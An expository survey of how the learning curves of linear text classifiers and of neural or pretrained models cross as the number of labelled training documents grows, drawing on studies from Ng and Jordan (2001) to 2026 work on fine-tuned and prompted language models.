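Even when word order affects the label, a network has to learn from labelled documents how to use it, so the same task can favour a linear SVM at 500 documents and a network at 50,000. A learning curve plots a model's test error or score against the number of labelled training documents. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as an average over all possible training sets of each size, because any single small set can be unusually helpful or misleading. The crossover size is the number of documents at which one model's curve overtakes another's.

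### Why learning curves can cross

Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier $f$ on new documents, and $R^*$ the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. Let $f_{\mathcal F}$ be the best classifier that a type of model can represent, such as the best possible set of word scores, and $f_n$ the classifier that training on $n$ documents actually produces. Then

$$R(f_n)=R^*+\big[R(f_{\mathcal F})-R^*\big]+\big[R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal F})\big].$$

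The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from what the model cannot represent and does not depend on the number of labelled documents. The second bracket is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a classifier using limited data and normally shrinks as $n$ grows.

A network that can reproduce a linear classifier and also use word order has an approximation error no higher than the linear classifier's. It also has more ways to fit chance patterns, so its estimation error tends to be larger at any given $n$. If the linear model has lower total error at small $n$ and the network has lower total error at large $n$, their error curves must cross at some $n$ in between.

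Standard upper bounds on estimation error shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. As an invented example, suppose a linear model's error is $0.10+n^{-0.5}$ and a network's is $0.05+3n^{-0.5}$. The two errors are equal when $0.05=2/\sqrt n$, which gives $\sqrt n=40$, or $n=1{,}600$ labelled documents.

| Labelled documents | Linear model's error | Network's error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 35.0% |
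| 400 | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6,400 | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| 160,000 | 10.3% | 5.8% |

Writing $a$ for the error each curve approaches and $b$ for the number in front of $n^{-0.5}$, the crossover size is

$$n_\times=\left(\frac{b_{\text{net}}-b_{\text{lin}}}{a_{\text{lin}}-a_{\text{net}}}\right)^2.$$

Because the formula for the crossover contains a square, small changes in its inputs can shift the crossover a lot. If word counts were nearly enough for the task and the linear model's floor were 0.06 instead of 0.10, the crossover would move from 1,600 documents to 40,000. With equal floors, the network would never catch up. Lowering the network's $b$ from 3 to 2, through better regularisation or word vectors learned from other data, would reduce the crossover to 400 documents. Pretraining the whole network also lowers $b$.

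A crossover is also hard to locate. In the example, the two models' scores differ by at most 1.4 points between 1,000 and 2,500 documents, and the standard error of a single score on a 1,000-document test set is about one point. Viering and Loog warn that the area under the learning curve, a common summary that averages over training sizes, cannot show a crossing. Averaged over the first four rows of the table, the linear model's error is 14.7% and the network's is 19.1%, although the network is the better choice with 6,400 documents.

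### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied an early and well-understood case of crossing learning curves without neural networks. They compared naive Bayes with logistic regression, which both produce a linear classifier for yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in each class, one word at a time, while logistic regression adjusts all the word scores together to predict the labels.

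With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it approaches the best linear classifier, while naive Bayes may converge to a worse one if words are not independent. The error that a method levels off at as data grows therefore depends on how the method learns as well as on what it can represent.

Naive Bayes can get close to its error floor with far fewer documents than logistic regression. Ng and Jordan showed that, with a vocabulary of $d$ words, logistic regression needs at most on the order of $d$ documents, while naive Bayes can need only on the order of $\log d$. The chance that any one frequency estimate is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of documents, so the number needed to keep all $2d$ estimates accurate at once grows only as $\log d$. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 words to 30,000 multiplies the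 requirement for logistic regression by 30 and the one for naive Bayes by about 1.5. The naive Bayes result holds only if, roughly, a good share of the words are informative and few documents lie near the decision boundary.

Ng and Jordan then ran both methods on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits. Naive Bayes usually led with little training data, and logistic regression usually caught up as the data grew. The few exceptions were mostly datasets too small to show a crossover. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and were more sceptical. They counted six of the original 15 datasets on which logistic regression had not shown its expected advantage. On the eight datasets with continuous features they largely reproduced the pattern. But a relative of naive Bayes that allows features to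 be correlated beat logistic regression on small samples and roughly matched it on large ones, so a method that does well with little data does not always fall behind with more.

The requirement of $d$ documents should not be applied to the linear SVM, because Ng and Jordan used logistic regression without regularisation and, when several boundaries separated the training data, picked one at random. An SVM would have picked the one with the widest margin.

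The same kind of reversal occurs between neural networks. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) compared an LSTM trained to predict the label from the text with one trained to model the text of documents in each class. With full training sets of 115,000 documents or more, the label-predicting LSTM scored higher on all six datasets, by 1.4 to 6.9 points. With 5 to 1,000 documents per class, the text-modelling LSTM scored higher in almost all cases on five of the six.

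### Eight datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million documents

The best-known claim about dataset size and text classifiers comes from Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. They considered most public datasets too small for CNNs and built eight larger ones. Their main model was a nine-layer CNN that takes characters as input instead of words, up to 1,014 of them. They also ran word-level CNNs and an LSTM. The linear baselines were logistic regression on raw counts or TF-IDF values of either the 50,000 most frequent words or the 500,000 most frequent n-grams of up to five words.

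"Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification" (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) reports that n-gram TF-IDF remained a strong candidate on datasets of up to several hundred thousand documents, and that character-level CNNs started to do better only at several million.

The table gives test error in percent. The 2015 columns show the lowest error in that study for any linear baseline on word or n-gram counts and the lowest for any network. The last two columns show errors converted from the accuracies in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016), which introduced fastText.

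| Dataset | Label | Training documents | Linear, 2015 | Network, 2015 | fastText with bigrams, 2016 | 29-layer CNN, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | topic | 120,000 | 7.64 | 8.55 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Sogou News | topic | 450,000 | 2.81 | 4.39 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| DBpedia | type of thing | 560,000 | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Yelp polarity | positive or negative | 560,000 | 4.36 | 4.60 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
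| Yelp full | one to five stars | 650,000 | 40.14 | 37.95 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| Yahoo Answers | topic | 1,400,000 | 28.96 | 28.80 | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| Amazon full | one to five stars | 3,000,000 | 44.74 | 40.43 | 39.8 | 37.0 |
| Amazon polarity | positive or negative | 3,600,000 | 7.98 | 4.93 | 5.4 | 4.3 |

The 2015 columns seem at first to support the conclusion fairly well. The linear baselines do better on the four smallest datasets, and the networks do better on the four largest, by three points on Amazon polarity.

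But the datasets differ in task as well as size. The three smallest are labelled by topic or type, and the two largest are both Amazon reviews. Yahoo Answers is the only topic task with over a million documents, and there the linear baseline and the network were only 0.16 points apart. That is 96 of the 60,000 test documents, a difference well within chance. The two Yelp datasets suggest that the type of task matters, although Zhang and colleagues thought it did not. Both come from the same collection of reviews. The linear baseline led by 0.2 points when the label was positive or negative, and trailed by 2.2 when it was a star rating. The star-rating dataset has only 90,000 more reviews, which can hardly explain the change.

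The comparison also favoured the networks, because the table takes the best of 17 networks and the best of only four linear baselines. Zhang and colleagues reported results for every model without model selection, so it is unclear how much better each could have been.

### What fastText did on the same datasets

The FastText experiments give partial evidence for linear models. Joulin and colleagues used word and bigram vectors of only 10 numbers each, chose the learning rate from four values on a validation set, and trained for five passes through the data.

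The use of word vectors makes fastText look like a small network, but Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that it is a linear classifier. If $x_i$ are the vectors of the $N$ words in a document and $B$ is the output layer, then

$$B\Big(\frac1N\sum_i x_i\Big)=\frac1N\sum_i Bx_i,$$

so each word simply contributes a fixed score to each class. They also proved that vectors with as many numbers as there are classes are enough to represent any such classifier. With 10 numbers, fastText can therefore represent every set of scores for its words and bigrams on all the datasets except DBpedia, which has 14 classes.

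FastText had a lower error than the best 2015 network on six of the eight datasets and tied on DBpedia. On Amazon polarity, the network had led the linear baselines by three points, but it led fastText by only half a point. On Amazon full, it had led the linear baselines by four points, but it did slightly worse than fastText. Much of the CNNs' apparent advantage on large datasets was due to the choice of linear baselines.

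Some of the size effect remains, however. The 29-layer CNN trailed fastText by 1.2 points on AG News, the smallest dataset, but led by 1.1, 2.8 and 1.1 points on the three largest. But one pass over Amazon polarity took the CNN 7 hours on a GPU, while fastText took 10 seconds on a CPU.

A network can also beat linear models with far fewer than several hundred thousand documents. *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) compares SVMs on n-grams with CNNs trained only on the labelled data, all tuned on held-out documents. With 25,000 film reviews, the error was 9.4% for the best SVM, 8.1% for logistic regression with naive Bayes weights, and 7.7% for the best CNN. With 15,564 Reuters stories in 55 topics, the error was 10.6% for the best SVM and 9.3% for the best CNN.

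The winning CNN on the Reuters stories ignored word order inside its 20-word windows. A version that kept the order had an error of 10.0%, which the paper attributes to its larger number of parameters. With this much data, the added estimation error outweighed the benefit of word order. This CNN won, but Kim's CNN had lost to the SVM on a different Reuters collection, which shows that the crossover size depends on the two models and the task, and that no single number of documents separates linear models from deep ones.

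### Varying the size of one dataset

A better design keeps the task fixed and changes only the number of training documents. Researchers shuffle one dataset and train on the first 100 documents, then the first 200, then the first 400, so that each training set contains the smaller ones. With nested subsets, a change in score comes from the added documents rather than from a different sample. Every model uses the same subsets and test set.

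Researchers repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and average the curves, because the first 100 documents in any one shuffle may happen to give unusually good results. Networks also need new random starting weights in each repeat. Viering and Loog add that hyperparameters should be tuned again at each size, because the best values can depend strongly on $n$. An SVM's best $C$ at 100 documents may be a poor choice at 10,000, and a curve drawn with one fixed value would understate the SVM's performance at one end.

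*TF-CR* (2020) compares ways of weighting word vectors on 16 datasets, using nested sets of this kind that grow from 1,000 to 90,000 documents in steps of 1,000. A baseline weighting generally did best on small training sets, but the new weighting overtook it on medium and large ones in all cases. Learning curves can therefore cross even when only the weighting of the input changes.

The most thorough study of linear models on small training sets is Riekert, Riekert and Klein (2021), *Simple Baseline Machine Learning Text Classifiers for Small Datasets*. They used 25,000 IMDB film reviews and six of the eight datasets from Zhang and colleagues. They tested 32 combinations of features, weighting and learning method at 22 training-set sizes, from 50 to 10,000 documents. They ran each combination on 20 random training sets of each size from each dataset, for a total of 98,560 runs. The random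 draws kept the class proportions constant, but Riekert and colleagues do not describe the smaller sets as subsets of the larger ones.

For small datasets, they recommended NBSVM, the linear SVM with naive Bayes weights, on words and bigrams. The features were binary (present or absent), multiplied by IDF, and normalised for length. The table gives this combination's average error in percent.

| Dataset | 50 documents | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 | All |
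|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 34.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| AG News | 61.2 | 28.0 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Sogou News | 21.7 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| DBpedia | 42.1 | 16.1 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Yelp polarity | 30.9 | 17.8 | 12.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Yelp full | 71.0 | 59.1 | 53.2 | 45.3 | 38.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | 81.9 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 33.3 | 24.7 |

Riekert and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that 300 documents give high accuracy and that labelling more rarely helps much. On AG News, the error fell from 28.0% with 300 documents to 17.4% with 1,000 and 10.5% with 10,000. On five of the seven datasets, the error with 10,000 documents was about half the error with 300, or less.

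The repeated draws are more useful than the advice. With 50 documents, the standard deviation between draws was 1.4 to 3.2 points, so the worse model could easily come out ahead in a comparison based on one draw. With 1,000 documents, the standard deviation was at most 0.6 points.

The best linear setup also changed with training set size. Bigrams lowered accuracy on AG News and Yahoo Answers when training sets were small and raised it when they were large. IDF weighting helped at small sizes, but the benefit shrank as the sets grew, and above 2,000 documents it hurt performance on both Yelp datasets. A linear baseline tuned for one size can therefore be weak at another.

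The "All" column also bears on the 2015 conclusion. On the full Yahoo Answers dataset of 1.4 million documents, NBSVM had an error of 24.7%, compared with 28.8% for the best 2015 network and 26.6% for the 29-layer CNN. The NBSVM figure comes from a single run, and it is probably slightly too low because Riekert and colleagues compared the combinations on the test sets. Part of the improvement over the 2015 baselines may come from length normalisation, which had the largest effect of any choice Riekert and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues had instead divided the features by the largest value. On Yelp star ratings, NBSVM still had a higher error than the best 2015 network and fastText, which again suggests that the kind of label matters as much as the number of documents.

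These curves also test the invented formula. Fitting $a+b/\sqrt n$ to the IMDB errors at 1,000 and 10,000 reviews gives $7.8 + 261/\sqrt n$ percent. The fitted formula predicts an error of 9.5% with all 25,000 reviews and 33.9% with 100, while the measured errors were 9.0% and 28.2%. The formula helps explain why the curves cross, but it is too rough to predict where they do.

Riekert and colleagues ran no deep networks in these experiments. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) compare linear and deep models directly at two training-set sizes. They were studying a way of choosing which documents to label, but as a control they trained a TF-IDF SVM, a CNN like Kim's and an LSTM on random samples. Both networks started from GloVe word vectors. The table gives errors in percent, averaged over ten runs.

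| Dataset | Labelled texts (approx.) | SVM | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 300 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 33.9 |
| | 600 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 32.0 |
| Questions, six types | 480 | 31.5 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| | 950 | 25.9 | 23.9 | 28.5 |
| Subjective or objective | 800 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| | 1,600 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 850 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
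| | 1,700 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 32.8 |

The SVM beat the LSTM in all eight comparisons, but it beat the CNN in only one, by 0.3 points. So the linear model does not always win when there are only a few hundred labelled texts. These texts are mostly single sentences, which give a linear classifier few known words to use, while the CNN's word vectors carried information from a much larger body of text. On the film reviews, the lead may have changed with more data, since the SVM was ahead at 850 sentences and the CNN at 1,700, but the gaps are small enough to be noise.

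*Empirical Comparisons of CNN with Other Learning Algorithms for Text Classification* reports no consistent winner among four algorithms over four collections and several training sizes. The CNN did not improve significantly as its training set grew, although some earlier experiments on legal document review had favoured CNNs once training sets were large.

Error does not always fall steadily as training data is added. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 24 methods on tabular data rather than text, with 25 random splits for each dataset. About 14% of the curves departed from the expected pattern by a statistically significant amount, either getting worse with more data at some point or improving in sudden jumps. The share was 5.7% for linear SVMs and 27.9% for a simple neural network. Two such curves can cross more than once as the training set grows.

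Yan and colleagues also found that crossing curves cause problems for a popular shortcut, which trains many candidate models on a small sample, discards the worst and repeats with more data. A small labelling pilot carries the same risk of discarding a model that would do better with more data. In the invented example, a team that tested both models on 400 documents would drop the network, and its error after labelling 6,400 would be 11.3% instead of 8.8%.

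## How pretrained models changed the comparison on small datasets

In the invented learning curves, the network started behind the linear model and caught up as the number of labelled documents grew. That network learned everything from the labels, while a pretrained model has much less left to learn from them. On some tasks this reverses the pattern, and the pretrained model's lead over the linear model is largest when labels are fewest.

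### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the usual example. It splits a text into words and pieces of words, gives each piece a vector, and updates the vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer relies on self-attention, which González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán (2020), in *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification*, write as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

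The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ have one row per piece, and the layer computes them from the current vectors with learned weights. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each piece is to every other piece, and $d_k$ is the length of a row of $K$. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1, so each piece's new vector is a weighted average over the whole text. "Bank" therefore gets different vectors beside "river" and "loan", whereas word2vec gives it the same vector in both.

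Pretraining needs no labels. BERT's developers hid 15% of the words in a large body of text and trained the network to predict them. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original. To fill the gap in "the team ___ the match", a network has to learn that "won" and "lost" fit and "bank" doesn't, which later helps it recognise sports stories.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, adds an output layer with random weights, and adjusts all the weights in small steps on the labelled documents. The standard BERT represents a text as 768 numbers, so the new layer for a two-class task has 2 × 769 = 1,538 weights, including biases. The other 110 million or so weights already have useful values from pretraining.

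Large language models have billions of weights, and adjusting them all takes more memory than one GPU has. The usual remedy, LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ is its output, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 32, then $A$ and $B$ together have one sixty-fourth as many weights as $W_0$. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each. Training changed only 84 million parameters, about 1% of the total.

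In the learning-curve formula, pretraining lowers $b$, the number in front of $n^{-0.5}$. Suppose the linear model's error is $0.10+n^{-0.5}$, as before, and a pretrained network's is $0.10+0.5n^{-0.5}$. The network's error is then 5 percentage points lower with 100 labelled documents and half a point lower with 10,000.

### BERT with a few hundred labels

The first experiments disagreed about whether pretrained models beat linear baselines on small datasets. González-Carvajal and Garrido-Merchán compared BERT with the best of several classifiers on TF-IDF features, and BERT won on all four of their tasks. Its accuracy was 93.9% against 90.1% on film reviews, 83.6% against 78.8% on tweets about disasters, 90.9% against 84.8% on Portuguese news, and 93.8% against 74.0% on Chinese hotel reviews. The hotel reviews were the smallest dataset, and the two researchers took the wide gap there as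 evidence that pretraining helps. A weak baseline may also explain the gap. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and their paper describes no step that splits the text into words, so the TF-IDF features may have been long strings that rarely occurred more than once.

In *Go Simple and Pre-Train on Domain-Specific Corpora*, Edwards, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) varied the number of labelled training examples on five datasets, covering two Twitter tasks, news topics, newsgroup posts and film reviews. The table gives micro-F1 averaged over the five datasets. One version of fastText started from general word vectors, and the other from vectors learned on text from the same domain as the task.

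| Labelled texts | Logistic regression, word frequencies | fastText, general vectors | fastText, matching vectors | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 54.8 | 34.4 |
| 500 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| 1,000 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 57.6 |
| 2,000 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| 5,000 | 56.8 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| All | 59.2 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.8 |

With 200 labels, BERT trailed logistic regression on all five datasets. It passed logistic regression at about 1,000 labels and the better version of fastText at about 2,000. Even with pretraining, the deep network still did worse than the simpler models on the smallest training sets, though it overtook them with fewer labels than earlier deep networks needed.

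BERT's scores at 200 labels are so low that its training was probably at fault. It got 7.9% on the 20 newsgroups, where guessing gets about 5%, and 54.3% on the film reviews, where guessing gets 50%. Edwards and colleagues trained it for four passes through the data at every size, which at 200 texts gives the randomly initialised output layer very few steps to learn the labels. The best method at that size also used vectors trained on extra text, either the unlabelled text of each full training set or, for the Twitter tasks, a separate collection of tweets.

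### Laya and TF-IDF from 143 to 2,818 examples

A pretrained model does better with very few labels if it can already answer questions like the one in the task. Laya, a model of this type with about 400 million parameters, takes a message, a question and a list of named options, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket, and returns a probability for each.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (November 2026) fine-tuned Laya on nested subsets of 2,818 labelled examples and compared it with logistic regression on word and character TF-IDF features, trained on the same subsets. They tested both models on the same 1,065 items from seven tasks, including ticket topics, urgency and hardware faults. The last column compares the models on identical examples, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the averages.

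| Labelled examples | Laya, accuracy | TF-IDF, accuracy | Laya's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | – | – |
| 143 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 21.1 (17.6 to 24.5) |
| 281 | 74.6 | 61.8 | 12.5 (9.2 to 16.2) |
| 564 | 79.8 | 71.3 | 8.9 (6.4 to 11.5) |
| 987 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 5.1 (2.2 to 8.0) |
| 1,413 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 3.8 (1.2 to 6.2) |
| 2,108 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 1.3 (−1.2 to 3.7) |
| 2,818 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 0.9 (−1.5 to 3.4) |

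Laya got 69.4% right without any of the labelled examples. The linear model needed between 281 and 564 examples to reach that accuracy. With 143 examples, about four per answer option, Laya led by 21 points, and the linear model needed about 728 examples to match Laya's score at 143. With 2,108 examples, the interval for the difference between the two models included zero.

Fitting $a+b/\sqrt n$ to the errors at 143 and 2,818 examples gives about $4.4+514/\sqrt n$ percent for TF-IDF and $9.4+195/\sqrt n$ percent for Laya. Laya's $b$ is much smaller, which is consistent with the argument about pretraining. By these fits, the linear model would overtake Laya near 4,000 examples, but that is beyond the range of the data, and the same formula was several points off when extrapolated on the film reviews.

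On one task, routing messages in several languages, the linear model had already overtaken Laya with the full training set, reaching 78.3% to Laya's 74.5%. Khan and Misri point out that Laya's encoder was pretrained mostly on English and splits words in other scripts into many pieces. So pretraining helps less on text unlike the text the model was pretrained on.

Wrong labels, which small hand-made datasets often contain, also hurt Laya less than the linear model. With 20% of the training labels replaced at random, Laya dropped 3.4 points and the linear model dropped 6.9. With 40% replaced, the drops were 8.7 and 19.5 points.

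Laya also gets fewer training steps on small subsets, so Khan and Misri tested whether this explained its lower scores. They trained it on the 143-example subset for 54 passes instead of four, to match the number of steps on the full set. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, and the model became badly overconfident. Most of the shortfall therefore came from having few examples.

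The evidence has serious limits. A language model wrote every training and test message, and the same model checked the labels in a second pass. Generated messages with the same answer tend to resemble each other, which probably makes the task easier for both methods than it would be with real tickets. Most subset sizes had only one training run, and two runs on 564 examples differed by 2.3 points. That difference is too small to cast doubt on the 21-point lead at 143 examples, but it is larger than Laya's lead at 2,108 or 2,818. The linear model's $C$ was also fixed at 10 for every size, which may have lowered its scores at some of them.

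### Why the companion study favoured TF-IDF

Nine days later, a study by an overlapping team seemed to show the opposite. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested how far Laya could be shrunk before its answers changed, with TF-IDF and logistic regression as a reference. Over 1,008 items from six tasks, the TF-IDF classifiers got 89.9% right and the fine-tuned Laya 84.2%. The training sets account for most of the difference.

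| Task | Test items | Examples for TF-IDF | Examples for Laya | TF-IDF, accuracy | Laya, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tickets | 58 | 233 | 233 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Hardware failure | 82 | 544 | 544 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Twelve support topics | 195 | 1,145 | 1,145 | 88.2 | 92.8 |
| Urgency | 78 | 148 | 148 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Routing in several languages | 322 | 1,707 | 399 | 91.9 | 73.9 |
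| Human resources | 273 | 443 | 0 | 90.1 | 84.2 |

On the four tasks where both methods had the same number of examples, Laya got 381 of 413 items right (92.3%) and TF-IDF got 364 (88.1%), though none of the four differences is statistically significant by itself. The linear classifiers lead overall because of the other two tasks. In one they had over four times as many examples as Laya, and in the other Laya had none. Khan and Tiwari acknowledge that the comparison is uneven.

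Laya answered 84.2% of the questions in the human resources task correctly without training on any examples from that task. A linear classifier cannot answer any questions without task-specific training examples, but a classifier of about two megabytes did better than Laya after training on 443 labelled examples. Khan and Tiwari did not test a version of Laya fine-tuned on those examples.

### Collections of several thousand documents

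Once a collection has thousands of documents, a linear model may have caught up with pretrained models or may still be far behind. In *A Comparison of SVM against Pre-trained Language Models*, Wahba, Madhavji and Steinbacher (2022) compared a linear SVM on TF-IDF features with BERT and three related models, and argued that pretrained models bring no significant gain. The table gives F1 scores.

| Collection | Documents | Linear SVM | Best pretrained model |
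|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 2,225 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,846 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| IT support tickets | 194,488 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Consumer complaints | 570,279 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Wahba and colleagues expected technical text to suit the SVM. Jargon tends to have one meaning, so context is less necessary for interpreting it, and BERT's vocabulary lacks many technical terms. For example, BERT splits "Kubernetes", a system for running software on many machines, into "ku", "ber", "net" and "es".

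Their results do not fully support their conclusion. The paper reports no significance tests, and the pretrained models had one fixed group of settings, including a limit of 256 word pieces per text, which cuts off the ends of long posts. The SVM's win on 20 Newsgroups depended on headers, footers and quotations, and its score dropped by 15% without them. Both methods scored close to the maximum on BBC News, the only very small collection. The ticket collection is so large that a tie on it would not be surprising even if BERT led with only 500 tickets. In a follow-up on three specialised datasets, *Attention is Not Always What You Need*, Wahba, Madhavji and Steinbacher (2023) again found the SVM comparable, this time against scores that other papers had reported.

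*Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Galke, Diera and colleagues, 2022) is much broader. The extended 2025 version compares 57 methods on single-label tasks, combining published scores with new experiments. Its five single-label collections have roughly 7,000 to 19,000 documents each. Two of them, R8 and R52, contain Reuters stories in 8 and 52 categories. The table gives the accuracy of selected methods.

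| Method | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, single words | 83.4 | 97.5 | 94.7 | 67.4 | 76.4 |
| WideMLP, TF-IDF | 84.2 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 66.1 | 76.3 |
| TextGCN (graph) | 80.9 | 94.0 | 89.4 | 56.3 | 74.6 |
| TextSSL (graph) | 85.3 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 70.6 | 79.7 |
| BERT | 87.2 | 98.0 | 96.2 | 71.5 | 86.6 |
| DeBERTa | 87.6 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 75.9 | 90.0 |
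| gMLP, no pretraining | 68.6 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 39.6 | 66.2 |

Fine-tuned pretrained models lead on every collection. BERT's margin over the SVM ranges from half a point on R8 to ten points on the film-review sentences, and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, has a larger margin than BERT on each collection. The gap is smallest where single words are enough to identify the label.

Researchers had been working actively on graph-based methods, which build a network of words and documents, linked where words occur together, and pass information along the links. WideMLP, a far simpler network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on top of word counts, beat the popular graph method TextGCN on all five collections, as did the linear SVM. Newer graph methods such as TextSSL beat the linear SVM, usually by one to three points, but score below BERT.

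TextGCN's better-known scores came from an easier setting, in which the training graph includes the test documents without their labels. It scored 68.4 on Ohsumed in that setting and 56.3 when the test documents were left out of training. A linear SVM trains without the test documents, so comparing its score with 68.4 favours TextGCN.

The last row of the table helps separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. Galke and colleagues trained gMLP, a deep network, from scratch, and it lost to the linear SVM on all five collections, by 28 points on Ohsumed. Its design differs from BERT's, so this is not a perfect control, but it suggests that a big modern network without pretraining does no better on small collections than the CNNs and HANs of the 2010s.

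Galke and colleagues also removed the word-position information from BERT's input. Its accuracy fell to 81.5% on 20 Newsgroups and 65.2% on Ohsumed, both below the SVM. On the film reviews it fell to 80.4%, still four points above the SVM. Removing the position information may have harmed BERT in other ways, since its pretraining relied on it, but the results fit the idea that linear models miss more when classifying sentiment than when classifying topics.

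Pretrained models led on six of seven multi-label collections. The exception was EconBiz, which involves assigning economics papers to 5,661 subjects from their titles. WideMLP with TF-IDF scored 45.4 there, and the best of the five standard pretrained models scored 42.1. The cut-off for assigning a label may explain the gap, because Galke and colleagues set it at 0.2 for WideMLP and 0.5 for the pretrained models, and a high cut-off misses rare subjects. A shortage of labeled examples does not explain it, since EconBiz has nearly a million training titles.

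### Prompted language models and naive Bayes

Prompting uses a language model without changing its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains a task description, the class names and the text to classify. A few-shot prompt also includes some labelled examples. The model's knowledge of the task comes from its pretraining and the prompt.

Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tried choosing the examples for few-shot prompts at random and by similarity to the text being classified. The second method needs a pool of labelled documents, so it resembles k-nearest neighbours with a language model choosing the label. They tested on 15 datasets where the task was to decide whether an article belonged in a medical review, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over every possible cut-off. Zero-shot prompts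 averaged a little over 0.4 and few-shot prompts nearly 0.5. Naive Bayes on word counts and fine-tuned pretrained models both reached 0.5, and a tuned random forest (a vote among many decision trees) reached 0.55.

The bug reports that Kanatov and colleagues used are harder for prompting because the labels follow the project's own habits. Models had to rate reports for the Eclipse software project as critical, major, minor or trivial. Two prompted models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored a macro-F1 of 30.5 and 32.1, while six TF-IDF classifiers scored 43.0 to 48.9. Fine-tuned versions of the two models scored 48.5 and 52.6. The better one was about level with CodeBERT, a pretrained model about a sixtieth of its size, which scored 51.8. Kanatov and colleagues warn that the prompted and fine-tuned runs also differed in software and starting weights, so fine-tuning may not account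 for all of the improvement.

Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*. They trained a version of naive Bayes on about 10,000 labelled texts per task and compared it with zero-shot prompting of five models that have 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and that anyone can download. They also fine-tuned two smaller pretrained models. The table gives accuracy for most of these models.

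| Model | Amazon reviews, positive or negative | AG News, 4 topics | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, TF-IDF | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 97.4 | 83.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 98.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 98.0 | 88.2 | 72.6 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 90.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 |

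Naive Bayes tied with the 27-billion-parameter model on both topic tasks and clearly lost to it on the Amazon reviews. Using a larger model did not help, as the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 97.8 on Amazon and 87.0 on AG News.

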